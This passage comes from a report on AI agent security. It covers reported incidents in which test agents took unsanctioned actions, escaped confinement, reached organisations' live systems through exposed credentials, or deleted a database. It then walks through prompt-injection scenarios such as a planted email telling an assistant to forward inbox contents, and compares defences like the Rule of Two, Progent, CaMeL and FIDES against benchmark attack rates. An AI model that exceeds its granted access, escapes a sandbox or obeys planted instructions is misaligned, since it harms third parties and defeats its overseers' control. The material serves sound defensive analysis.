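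One similar incident looks like an honest mistake. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test run by Irregular, a security company. Irregular meant to keep the models off the internet but misconfigured the environment. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so the model attacked that website. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents from that summer. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' live systems, and one of these incidents went undetected for months.

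### India's October disclosure

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory about AI agents that had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations. In *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, Aryan quotes CERT-In as saying this happened during "research and evaluation activity". The agents used login credentials that organisations had left exposed and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. They read business records, including personal data and confidential material. CERT-In concluded that they had exceeded the authority their tasks gave them.

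None of the organisations detected the access. The AI companies found it in internal reviews and told CERT-In, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. The harm is hard to assess. The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems* reports that CERT-In has not identified the companies, the organisations or the datasets, and that nobody outside the investigation knows how many people the access affected.

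CERT-In also reported attacks in which criminals used agents to make money. These attacks show what agents can do for an attacker, but not how often agents go beyond what a well-meaning deployer authorised.

### Would tighter limits have prevented the laboratory incidents?

The UK incident is the clearest case for narrower permissions. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, observes that AISI's agents never left their sandbox. AISI had given them internet access, and they used it for purposes it had not sanctioned. AISI could have let them download tools from a few sites and blocked them from posting or sending messages, which would probably have stopped the worst actions. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind. Reducing the agents' autonomy by having a person approve each public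 post would probably have worked too, since the approver would have had little reason to let a test agent contact strangers.

In the Irregular test, the planned isolation from the internet would have been enough if it had been in place. The Hugging Face breach was harder to prevent, because OpenAI had already confined the agents and they escaped. A stricter policy would not have helped without a stronger barrier to enforce it. Closer supervision might have prevented the breach, but only if the supervisors had recognised the danger. Staff looked into the warning on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

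Neither remedy fits the Medicare case well. OpenAI could have kept the agent off the internet, but it would then have had to supply saved copies of the relevant pages or give up most of the research. Requiring approval for each new site might not have helped either, because a Medicare statistics portal is an obvious place to research medical spending. The approver would have had to examine what the agent was doing there.

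Access limits at either the laboratories or the affected organisations could have prevented the incidents in India. CERT-In advises laboratories to block network access by default during evaluations, and advises organisations to remove exposed credentials and give cloud accounts only the access they need. Sandeep Shukla, who directs the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, told The Indian Express that the lesson is about "our organisations failing to do their job". Better security would have kept these agents out, but weak security at an Indian company did not give a laboratory's agent the authority to read its records, and the company had no say in how the laboratory set up its tests. Too little detail is public to judge whether closer supervision would have helped.

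### What incident counts cannot show

An incident can show that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Suppose ten companies report that an agent deleted a live database. The rate would be one in a thousand if agents had done 10,000 comparable jobs, but one in a million if they had done 10 million. Nobody has published the number of uneventful sessions on Replit, or on most other products.

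OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its review covered billions of runs, so incidents per run may be very rare. But dividing one number by the other would not give a meaningful rate, because the review was still going on in October, many of the runs may have had no access to outside systems, and one run can affect several organisations.

AISI reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. Even if the runs had been independent, a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%. But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts that later agents found and used, along with messages offering to collaborate, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions belonged to a single sustained effort. Repeating the test could therefore produce a very different figure.

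Applying that figure to a business would be a further leap, because AISI had switched off filters that commercial customers normally get and had given the agents a hard hacking challenge. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. An agent that processes invoices has less reason to attack anyone. But a business agent often has legitimate access to payments and customer records, so it can cause harm without breaking in anywhere.

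The length and difficulty of the work may matter more than whether it is a test. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, argues that an agent is unlikely to do something criminal during a back-and-forth chat. He thinks the risk rises sharply when someone gives an agent a long task with difficult goals and leaves it unattended. That would describe some of the overnight coding runs that engineers value most. Korman sells products for this problem and gives no figures, but his view is consistent with AISI's suspicion that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules.

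Incident counts also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. In Australia and India, the affected organisations learned of the breaches only because AI companies told them. Outside researchers have found activity by OpenAI's agents that was not publicly known. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. The agents also requested a single page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times.

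Detection depends heavily on how hard an organisation looks. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, using about 7,000 specialised processors to search 50 petabytes of data. Few businesses could search their own records on a similar scale. Korman points out that collecting logs isn't enough either, because OpenAI had the logs all along and still missed the behaviour. The shortage of public cases from ordinary businesses could therefore mean that their agents behave better, that these businesses monitor less, or that they don't disclose what they find.

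## Why is a combination of tools riskier than each tool alone?

A deployer can find some risks in advance by looking at an agent's tools in combination. If the invoice agent can read strangers' email, look up suppliers' bank details and send messages, an instruction hidden in a stranger's email could make it send those details to an outside address, even though each tool looks harmless by itself.

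### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named a combination of three elements: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

A stranger can use the invoice agent to steal bank details only if the agent can read documents from outsiders, open the vendor record and send data outside the company. If it reads only documents that colleagues wrote, the stranger has no way to deliver the instruction. If it can't open the vendor record, it may obey the instruction but has no bank details to send. If it can't send anything outside the company, it may collect the bank details but can't get them to the stranger.

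This reasoning holds even if the model follows every planted instruction, which matters because Willison, like the NCSC, doubts that anyone can reliably stop models from doing so. Companies sell filters that they claim catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that rate inadequate in web security, where attackers can keep trying.

The outbound channel is the easiest part to underestimate, because any tool that makes web requests can carry data out, even if it only loads images. By June 2025 Willison had counted more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the outbound channel.

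A vendor can't do this for a combination that its customer assembles. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to agents, makes it easy to mix tools from different sources. Sometimes a single tool has enough capabilities to create the same risk. GitHub's official MCP connector could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes.

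Some agents have all three properties by design. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, cites Microsoft's analysis of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw can read private files, take in web pages and email, and act on external services. No security boundary separates the component that reads untrusted content from the tools that act. This is hard to patch because it follows from how the product works.

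### How often harmless tools combine badly

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a security team can't sensibly discuss each one.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in a public registry called ClawHub. The study collected 1,520 "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts that give an agent new functions. The study's scanner cleared 651 of these individually, but it flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of cleared skills because of what the two could do together. In the most common case, one skill could read files and the other could send data over the internet.

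Wang and colleagues designed the scanner to raise too many warnings rather than too few. A human reviewer, assisted by two models, checked 200 warnings. The results suggest that about 18% of all warnings (range 11% to 27%) pointed to a real risk. One pair of skills can trigger several warnings. Assuming that a pair's warnings tend to be right or wrong together, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of pairs are risky. At that rate, an agent with 20 randomly chosen skills, each cleared individually, would have about eight risky pairs.

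An agent with access to a risky combination of tools will not necessarily use it, and whether it tries depends on the model. Wang and colleagues directly asked several models to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 went no further than the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. In a separate test of six other models, compliance was highest when the agent had no skills installed.

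In another 27 trials, the request came as a planted instruction, and no model acted on it. This is encouraging, but an attack that succeeds around one time in ten could still fail 27 times in a row, and a real attacker can make many more attempts.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A reviewer can avoid examining every pair of tools by noting which risky properties each tool brings and looking at the total. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October 2025, does this with three properties:

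- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by making a payment or deleting a record. Meta holds that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent must have no more than two of these three properties within a session. A new session begins when the agent restarts with a fresh context window, which is the text the model works from. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

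Meta adapted the name from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Under that rule, which Willison (2025) attributes to *Chromium Docs*, programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

The lethal trifecta describes only data theft, but Meta's Rule of Two also covers other harms, such as a forged invoice that tricks an agent into paying a fraudster. Under the rule, the payment system counts as a sensitive system and the payment as a change of state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this broader coverage and called the rule the best practical advice available while defences against injection remain unreliable.

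### What each permitted pair gives up

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new email, searches the user's inbox for context and sends replies. A spam message contains an instruction to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can succeed. The table shows Meta's three ways to stop it and what the user would give up with each.

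| Properties kept | Restriction | Why the attack fails | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C: private data and sending | Email-Bot reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model | It can't summarise or answer messages from anyone new |
| A and C: strangers' messages and sending | Email-Bot has no sensitive data or systems, for example because it runs in a test environment | It has nothing valuable to forward | It can't use the real inbox, so it can't keep track of updates or look up earlier messages |
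| A and B: strangers' messages and private data | Email-Bot sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The message to the attacker never leaves | It can't answer a new contact by itself, and the user has to read drafts |

Restricting what an inbox assistant sends (the last row) probably reduces its usefulness least, since it can still read and summarise everything. Email-Bot would be almost useless without private data, but that restriction suits an agent that researches topics on the web. Meta suggests running such an agent's browser in a sandbox where the user is not logged in to anything.

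Meta gives the example of a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems and is kept away from untrusted text. Filters admit material according to who wrote it, and a person reviews anything they wrongly exclude. The agent can then change live systems without constant approvals, but it can't freely read public documentation or customers' bug reports. The protection also depends on the filters admitting only trustworthy material, but a trusted colleague could paste in a stranger's text, or an attacker could take over the colleague's account.

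The invoice agent has to read strangers' documents and look up private records, so the deployer would have to restrict its actions. Meta describes a travel assistant that asks the user to confirm any action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. By that standard, a clerk would confirm all 40 of the agent's daily payments. But Meta also lets Email-Bot write to trusted recipients without approval, which suggests that some actions may not need confirmation. The payment system could let the agent pay without approval, but only into accounts that the company had already verified. A planted instruction might still get the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice, but that money would be easier to recover than money sent to an attacker.

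### Switching from one pair to another

An agent can sometimes read untrusted text, access private data and cause an outside effect in one session, as long as it never does all three in that order. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access but no access to anything sensitive. It later gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate, and it can't switch back.

In an example from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an employee asks an agent to look up a newly reported software flaw on the internet and check whether the company's system for training AI models uses the affected software. The agent may legitimately have access to both the web and the company's models, which are very valuable. The paper proposes a fixed policy that stops one agent from holding such permissions together. With Meta's switch, the agent could read about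 the flaw, lose its internet connection, and then inspect the training system and report to the employee.

The switch can't safely be reversed, because everything the agent read online is still in its context window. A web page could have contained instructions to collect private files and send them out at the next opportunity. If the deployer restored the connection after the agent had seen those files, the agent could then follow those instructions. Meta's third property also covers changes of state, so the agent should have read-only access to internal systems after the switch. Otherwise a planted instruction could make it delete something without communicating with anyone.

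This order of work makes the agent somewhat less flexible. If it finds an unfamiliar component in the training system, it can't look the component up online without starting a new session. The new session protects the company only if nothing malicious carries over from the old one, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions may carry over an attacker's instructions. In OpenClaw's case, *ASTELD* points out that an attacker could get the agent to change its own memory files, so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart.

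### How well does the rule hold up?

An agent with only two capabilities that the rule permits together can still do harm. The UK AI Security Institute's test agents roughly matched one such pair, untrusted input and outside action, and one of them still tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Critics raised a similar objection soon after Meta published the rule, because its diagram labelled this pair "safe". Meta changed the label to "lower risk". One of the people who wrote the rule explained that an agent without access to sensitive systems should be able to change only things that don't matter to its user's security. That answers the objection for the user, but not for other people, such as those who own the software project.

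An agent that can't act on its own may still mislead someone who can. If the invoice agent can only read documents and draft recommendations, a forged letter could cause it to report that a supplier has changed banks. The clerk might then update the record and pay the fraudster.

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database needed only access to live data and the ability to change it, and the Rule of Two allows that combination. The rule also would not have stopped OpenAI's hypothetical agent from renewing a subscription without authority if everything the agent had read came from trusted colleagues.

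Combining tools can also disclose too much when all of them fall under the same one of Meta's properties, access to private data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a personal assistant that combines a calendar, location data, email and contacts, and might infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals separately. Adding more such tools does not change how many of Meta's properties the agent has. The paper concludes that least privilege has to cover whole workflows and the information an agent derives, but finds no settled method for doing this.

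Meta anticipates much of this criticism. It says that satisfying the rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes, excessive privileges, spam or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. It says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it. It also accepts that a compliant design can fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Given these limits, the rule is a way to prevent the worst results of prompt injection, not a general safety test.

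The harder objection is that many valuable tasks need all three properties. An agent that answers customers has to read messages from strangers, look up their accounts and send replies. A coding agent that works overnight may need public documentation, private code and the ability to submit changes. The rule allows these tasks under supervision, but much of their benefit comes from running unsupervised. Meta acknowledges that some sought-after uses fit the rule badly, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI systems will eventually do the checking, but says it is still researching this. For now, deployers of such agents must accept slower work, a less useful agent or some risk of a successful attack.

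### Permissions that combine across agents

Agents that exchange information freely can have the lethal trifecta as a group even if no single agent has it. A company might, for example, try to satisfy the rule by having one agent read strangers' email, another look up private records and a third send messages. An instruction planted in an email can then pass from the first agent to the second, and the private records can pass from the second to the third.

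Agents can also combine permissions without any planted text. Suppose one agent adds new suppliers to the vendor record, and the invoice agent pays any supplier on it. Together they can invent a supplier and pay it, which neither could do alone. Accounts departments have long divided these two jobs between employees to prevent fraud. Dividing them between agents protects the company only if neither agent can get the other to do its part.

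*Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that checking each action separately can't solve this problem, because every action may be permitted on its own. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument on groups of agents. Several agents each contributed part of a protected record, and another agent combined the parts and proposed sending the record to a prohibited destination. Checking each contribution separately let 413 of 480 prohibited actions go ahead, while checking the combined material stopped them all. The same number of authorised actions, 459 of 480, succeeded with either check.

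Zhang and colleagues constructed these cases to isolate the mechanism, so the 86% failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary workplaces. In a further test, where models wrote the messages themselves, the agents assembled a prohibited record in only 3 of 60 cases. They also completed only 15 of 60 authorised actions, so the low figure may partly reflect agents that were bad at the task. The combined check also has limits. When Zhang and colleagues spread a record across as many agents as possible, it failed to link the pieces in 19 of 168 cases, even though it had all of them.

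### Least autonomy

Ideally, security teams would find dangerous groups of agents before deploying them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to do this on paper. Under least privilege, a reviewer checks what each agent can access. Under what Parisel calls least autonomy, the reviewer also considers what each agent could cause through other agents it can influence.

Parisel starts with a measure of how far apart two resources are within an organisation. The organisation is a tree, with the whole company at the root and divisions, departments and teams below it. The distance between two different resources is

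d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources. The root has depth 0. F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that increases with the sensitivity of the resources. Parisel calls the result a "compositional blast radius", but it measures organisational distance, not harm.

The table applies the formula to the imaginary company in Parisel's paper, with F set to 1.35, a middle value on the scale.

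| Two resources | Smallest unit containing both | D | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit evidence and a legal file | The whole company | 0 | 0.675 |
| A financial data feed and a key for signing software | Operations division | 1 | 0.169 |
| A market report and a bank transfer | Finance department | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two queues in the financial controls team | Financial controls team | 3 | 0.011 |

Each step down the tree divides the distance by four. Because F can at most double the result, two very sensitive resources in one department still score lower than two ordinary resources in different departments.

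The next step is to find which agents can influence others, either by writing to something they read or by exchanging messages with them. Parisel treats messaging as two-way even when one agent only gives orders, because the reply could contain planted instructions. He records a link if the resources involved are at least a certain distance apart. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes everything it can do, plus everything that agents further along its links can do.

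A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the organisation has explicitly authorised every link, and no linked agents can combine in specified dangerous ways, such as when one controls an approval that gives the other access. In Parisel's example, one agent can write to a queue that authorises software releases, and another reads both the queue and the release files. Each agent stays well within the distance limit, but the analysis flags the pair because of the approval.

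The numbers depend on how the organisation draws the tree, assigns the sensitivity values and sets the cut-offs. Parisel describes the cut-offs as policy decisions. The example is illustrative, and Parisel does not test the method on a real company or show that it predicts incidents. A flagged pair deserves a review, but the flag doesn't prove that either agent would misuse its access.

Organisational distance can also be a poor guide to danger. If the vendor record and the payment system both belong to the finance department, the distance between them is at most 0.063, even with the highest value of F. Parisel's example records a link only at 0.219 or above, so it would miss the two agents that can invent a supplier and pay it, if everything else they use is also in finance. A lower cut-off would catch them but flag many more pairs. Parisel expects ordinary least privilege to deal with risks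 this close together. The formula also treats reading and deleting the same file alike, because it measures only where resources are.

A company can still apply the idea without the formula by listing what each agent can read, change and send, and which other agents it can pass information to. OpenAI recommends reviewing tools both alone and in combination, and repeating the review when a tool changes. For example, an update may allow a read-only connector to change or send data. The agent would then have a new combination of permissions even though nobody at the company had given it another tool.

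## How much usefulness do security limits cost?

Restricting what an agent can read, access or send makes it less useful, and the Rule of Two doesn't indicate how much less. Researchers estimate the loss by giving agents a set of tasks and planting malicious instructions in some of the material. Measured losses range from almost none of the tasks to all of them. The loss depends heavily on whether the agent can settle its plan before it starts reading.

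### What the tests measure

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures that recur across this research. Completion without attack is the share of users' tasks the agent finishes when nobody interferes. Completion under attack is the same share when the material the agent reads contains a planted instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

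Task completion under attack should be measured separately, because an agent can resist an attack and still fail to complete the user's task. Li and colleagues tested a filter that, when it detects an injection, discards the whole document, including the parts the agent needs for the task. With this filter, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 60% of tasks when it was not under attack and 21% when it was.

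The figures in this table are invented. They show how a company might compare four designs for its invoice agent.

| Design | Completed without attack | Completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limits | 92% | 80% | 30% |
| Filter on incoming text | 70% | 45% | 12% |
| Payments only to verified accounts | 88% | 84% | 4% |
| Plan fixed before the agent opens an invoice | 68% | 68% | 0% |

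Verified accounts beat the filter on all three measures, so the company has no reason to choose the filter alone. The choice between verified accounts and a fixed plan is harder, because the fixed plan stops every attack in the test but leaves 20 more of every 100 invoices for a clerk.

The better choice depends on how common attacks are and how much they cost. Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a year, ten of which contain an attack, and each invoice the agent finishes saves £3 of a clerk's time. Verified accounts would save £6,000 a year more than the fixed plan but let through 0.4 attacks a year on average, so they are the better choice if a successful attack costs less than £15,000. If fraudsters send 100 attacks a year instead of ten, that threshold falls to £1,500.

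These measures leave out some drawbacks of security limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems and recommends also measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 33 of 41 defences needed extra computation.

### Exposing fewer tools

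An invoice agent doesn't need the payment function when a clerk only wants a summary of an email. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, built a system that decides before each step which tools the agent gets. Developers label every tool with what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The system makes a risky tool available only when the tool is part of a sequence of steps that leads to the goal and a trusted step has established that its use is authorised. For example, when replying to a colleague's email, the agent can't see the sending tool until the system has confirmed the recipient.

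Iyer and Babu tested this on RiskGate, their own benchmark of 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B, on 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before its use was authorised. Every model made the attacker's call in 25% of trials with an earlier method that exposes only the tools needed for the next step but ignores risk, and no model made it with the new method. Under both methods, the models completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool. The new method used about 17% more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

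The zero follows almost automatically from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the system withholds. The 25% also depends on the test's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge the authorisation, the new method's attack success rate rose to 25% as well. The method also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation. For example, once the invoice agent has the payment function for a genuine invoice, planted text could still give it the wrong account number.

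The restriction can reduce the agent's usefulness much more if the deployer chooses a poor value for λ, the weight given to risk. The system chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the route's total risk. A high-risk tool counts as 4. Suppose the agent could reach its goal in one step with a high-risk tool or in four steps without it. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the system picks it, then withholds the tool because nobody has authorised it, and the agent gets stuck. With λ = 2, the shortcut scores 9 and the system takes the longer route.

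In a test with a simulated agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could, half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed because of the lower setting. The higher setting caused no failures, and no attack succeeded at either setting. The lower setting therefore made the agent less useful without making it more secure.

### Writing permissions for each task

Permissions can also control how an agent uses a tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model turns the user's request into rules, such as one that allows Slack messages only to a particular person. An ordinary program then checks each tool call and blocks anything the rules don't allow. For the invoice agent, a rule could limit payments to the account on the supplier's record.

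The rules have to change when the agent discovers what a task involves. In one example, a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that Alice emailed. When the agent opens the email, it learns that it must read recent messages and post a summary to Slack. The model proposes new rules, and a program that tests logical statements checks whether they add any permissions. Narrower rules take effect immediately, but wider ones need approval.

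Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion stayed about the same. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little change in task completion. In both tests, they assumed a careless user who approves every request to widen the rules. With a careful human reviewer, the AgentDojo attack success rate fell to zero. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so the reviewer's workload would be modest on tasks like these.

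### Separating instructions from untrusted data

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), tries to stop untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the agent first writes a program for the task. Ordinary security methods can then check what the program does and where it sends data. For example, a request to pay the bill in a file becomes two steps: read the file, then send the money. The file can supply the amount but can't add a step. According to Li and colleagues, CaMeL brought attack success on AgentDojo close to zero while keeping task completion high.

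A related system called FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted data from the model that plans the work. For example, if the plan depends on whether an email asks for a meeting, a separate model can read the email and return only a yes or no, which is too short to contain an attacker's instruction.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested a version of FIDES without these restricted answers on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies enforced. But the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 75% to 59% for office work, 70% to 41% for travel, 99% to 53% for banking and 93% to 48% for Slack.

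Many of the banking failures were intentional, because the tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. The invoice agent has a similar difficulty, because every invoice is a request for money from someone outside the company.

How much usefulness an agent loses also depends on the security policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The agent completed 83.7% of tasks with the benchmark's built-in defence alone. Adding a policy based on where data came from reduced this to 62.5%, and adding FIDES's policy instead reduced it to 33.2%.

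### The cost on less predictable work

AgentDojo suits systems that fix a plan in advance, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks covering shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require the agent to do so. Each task includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's prompt to log in first, so an agent that ignores all third-party instructions can't finish.

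The table shows results for two of the models. With Tool Filter, a model chooses the tools once, at the start, which is a simpler form of tool restriction than Iyer and Babu's.

| Limit | Model | Completed without attack | Completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 57.0% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | GPT-4o | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
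| Tool Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Progent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.1% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tool Filter often removed tools that the agent later needed. Progent's model made errors when writing rules for a larger set of tools, and these built up until the rules blocked almost everything useful. CaMeL completed no tasks because it could not plan any of them fully in advance. This result is little evidence of how much CaMeL would reduce an agent's usefulness on routine work.

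These losses are probably larger than a business would see, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. In a business, an invoice agent could ask a clerk when it got stuck. The researchers also chose older models because newer ones have probably trained on the standard attack used in the test, although they report that the defences struggled with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 too.

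Some defences improve security without making the agent less useful. Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model trained to resist planted instructions, completed 55% of the tasks when not under attack, compared with 10% for the original. Attacks still succeeded against it 9.0% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the original.

Strict limits should make the invoice agent only slightly less useful when it matches an invoice to an order and pays a known supplier, because the steps are the same each time. They would reduce its usefulness much more when it has to search old correspondence for a missing order. The flexibility to handle such cases was one of the reasons to use an agent instead of conventional software.

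### Attack rates in two commercial products

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Product and mode | Model | Attack success |
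|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Auto-review, Codex's automatic permission check, reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so it had almost nothing left to prevent. The gap between the products therefore seems to come mostly from the models.

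Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, which favour its own products, though it says Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from it. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. This could have favoured either company. Attacks that worked on one Claude model might be more likely to work on other Claude models, but Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on older ones.

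Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. More importantly for a deployer, Anthropic's account doesn't include how many legitimate tasks the agents completed in these scenarios, so the results compare security but not how much the security measures reduced usefulness.

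### Why a low rate is not a ceiling

Even if real attacks resembled those in the test, zero successes would not prove that the true success rate is zero. If all 720 attempts against a model were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If the test amounted to only 72 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

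Real attackers can also look beyond a tester's list for the attack that works best against a particular agent and, as Willison warned about filters, they can keep trying. An attacker who sends 100 malicious invoices, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter on a DeepSeek-v4-Pro agent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to zero, but it also lowered task completion without attacks from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defended agent still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks did with no filter. A company that ran only the fixed test would have given up 35 percentage points of completion and wrongly concluded that its agent was safe.

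The same model can also get very different scores in different tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a large public competition in which the more robust models, including GPT-5, carried out the attacker's action in only 1% to 3% of cases. In *ToolHazard* (2026), four kinds of attack each succeeded against GPT-5 more than 40% of the time. An attack success rate depends on the model, the attacks and the tasks, so a deployer can't simply apply a published rate to its own agent.

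Limits enforced outside the model are less exposed to this problem. If the payment system sends money only to verified accounts, a more convincing forged invoice won't get money sent to an unverified one. An attacker would have to get a false account verified or find a fault in the payment system.

### Do better models shrink the trade-off?

The same security limit can reduce an agent's usefulness less when the agent runs on a better model. In tests of FIDES, replacing GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68% with the policies still enforced. The stronger model was better at working with data it could not see.

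The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are harder to manipulate. *ToolHazard* found that newer generations were only slightly safer. In the public competition, attacks tended to succeed less often against models that scored higher on difficult science questions, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31). A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its general capability. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested twelve models and found no simple relationship between scale and security across model families.

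A model can also resist injection by ignoring too much. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) compared security with fidelity, broadly how well a model preserves the content it works with. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% for security and 67.7% for fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.4% and 90.4%. No model did very well on both, and larger models mostly gained on one measure and lost on the other. The Trajectory Labs results suggest that newer Claude models resist attacks better, but they don't show whether fidelity has also improved.

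Any improvement also depends on the deployer keeping its limits in place. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had created a rule letting some commands run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users may have created these rules because they were tired of prompts rather than because better models reassured them. None of these studies isolates the effect of better models on the access people grant.

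Giving an agent more access can cancel out the gain from a safer model. Suppose a new model reduces the invoice agent's attack success rate from 5% to 1%, and the company responds by raising the payment limit from £5,000 to £50,000. If each successful attack takes the maximum single payment, the expected loss per attempted attack doubles from £250 to £500. If the company had kept the old limit, the expected loss would have fallen to £50.

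## How can an organisation decide what an agent may do alone?

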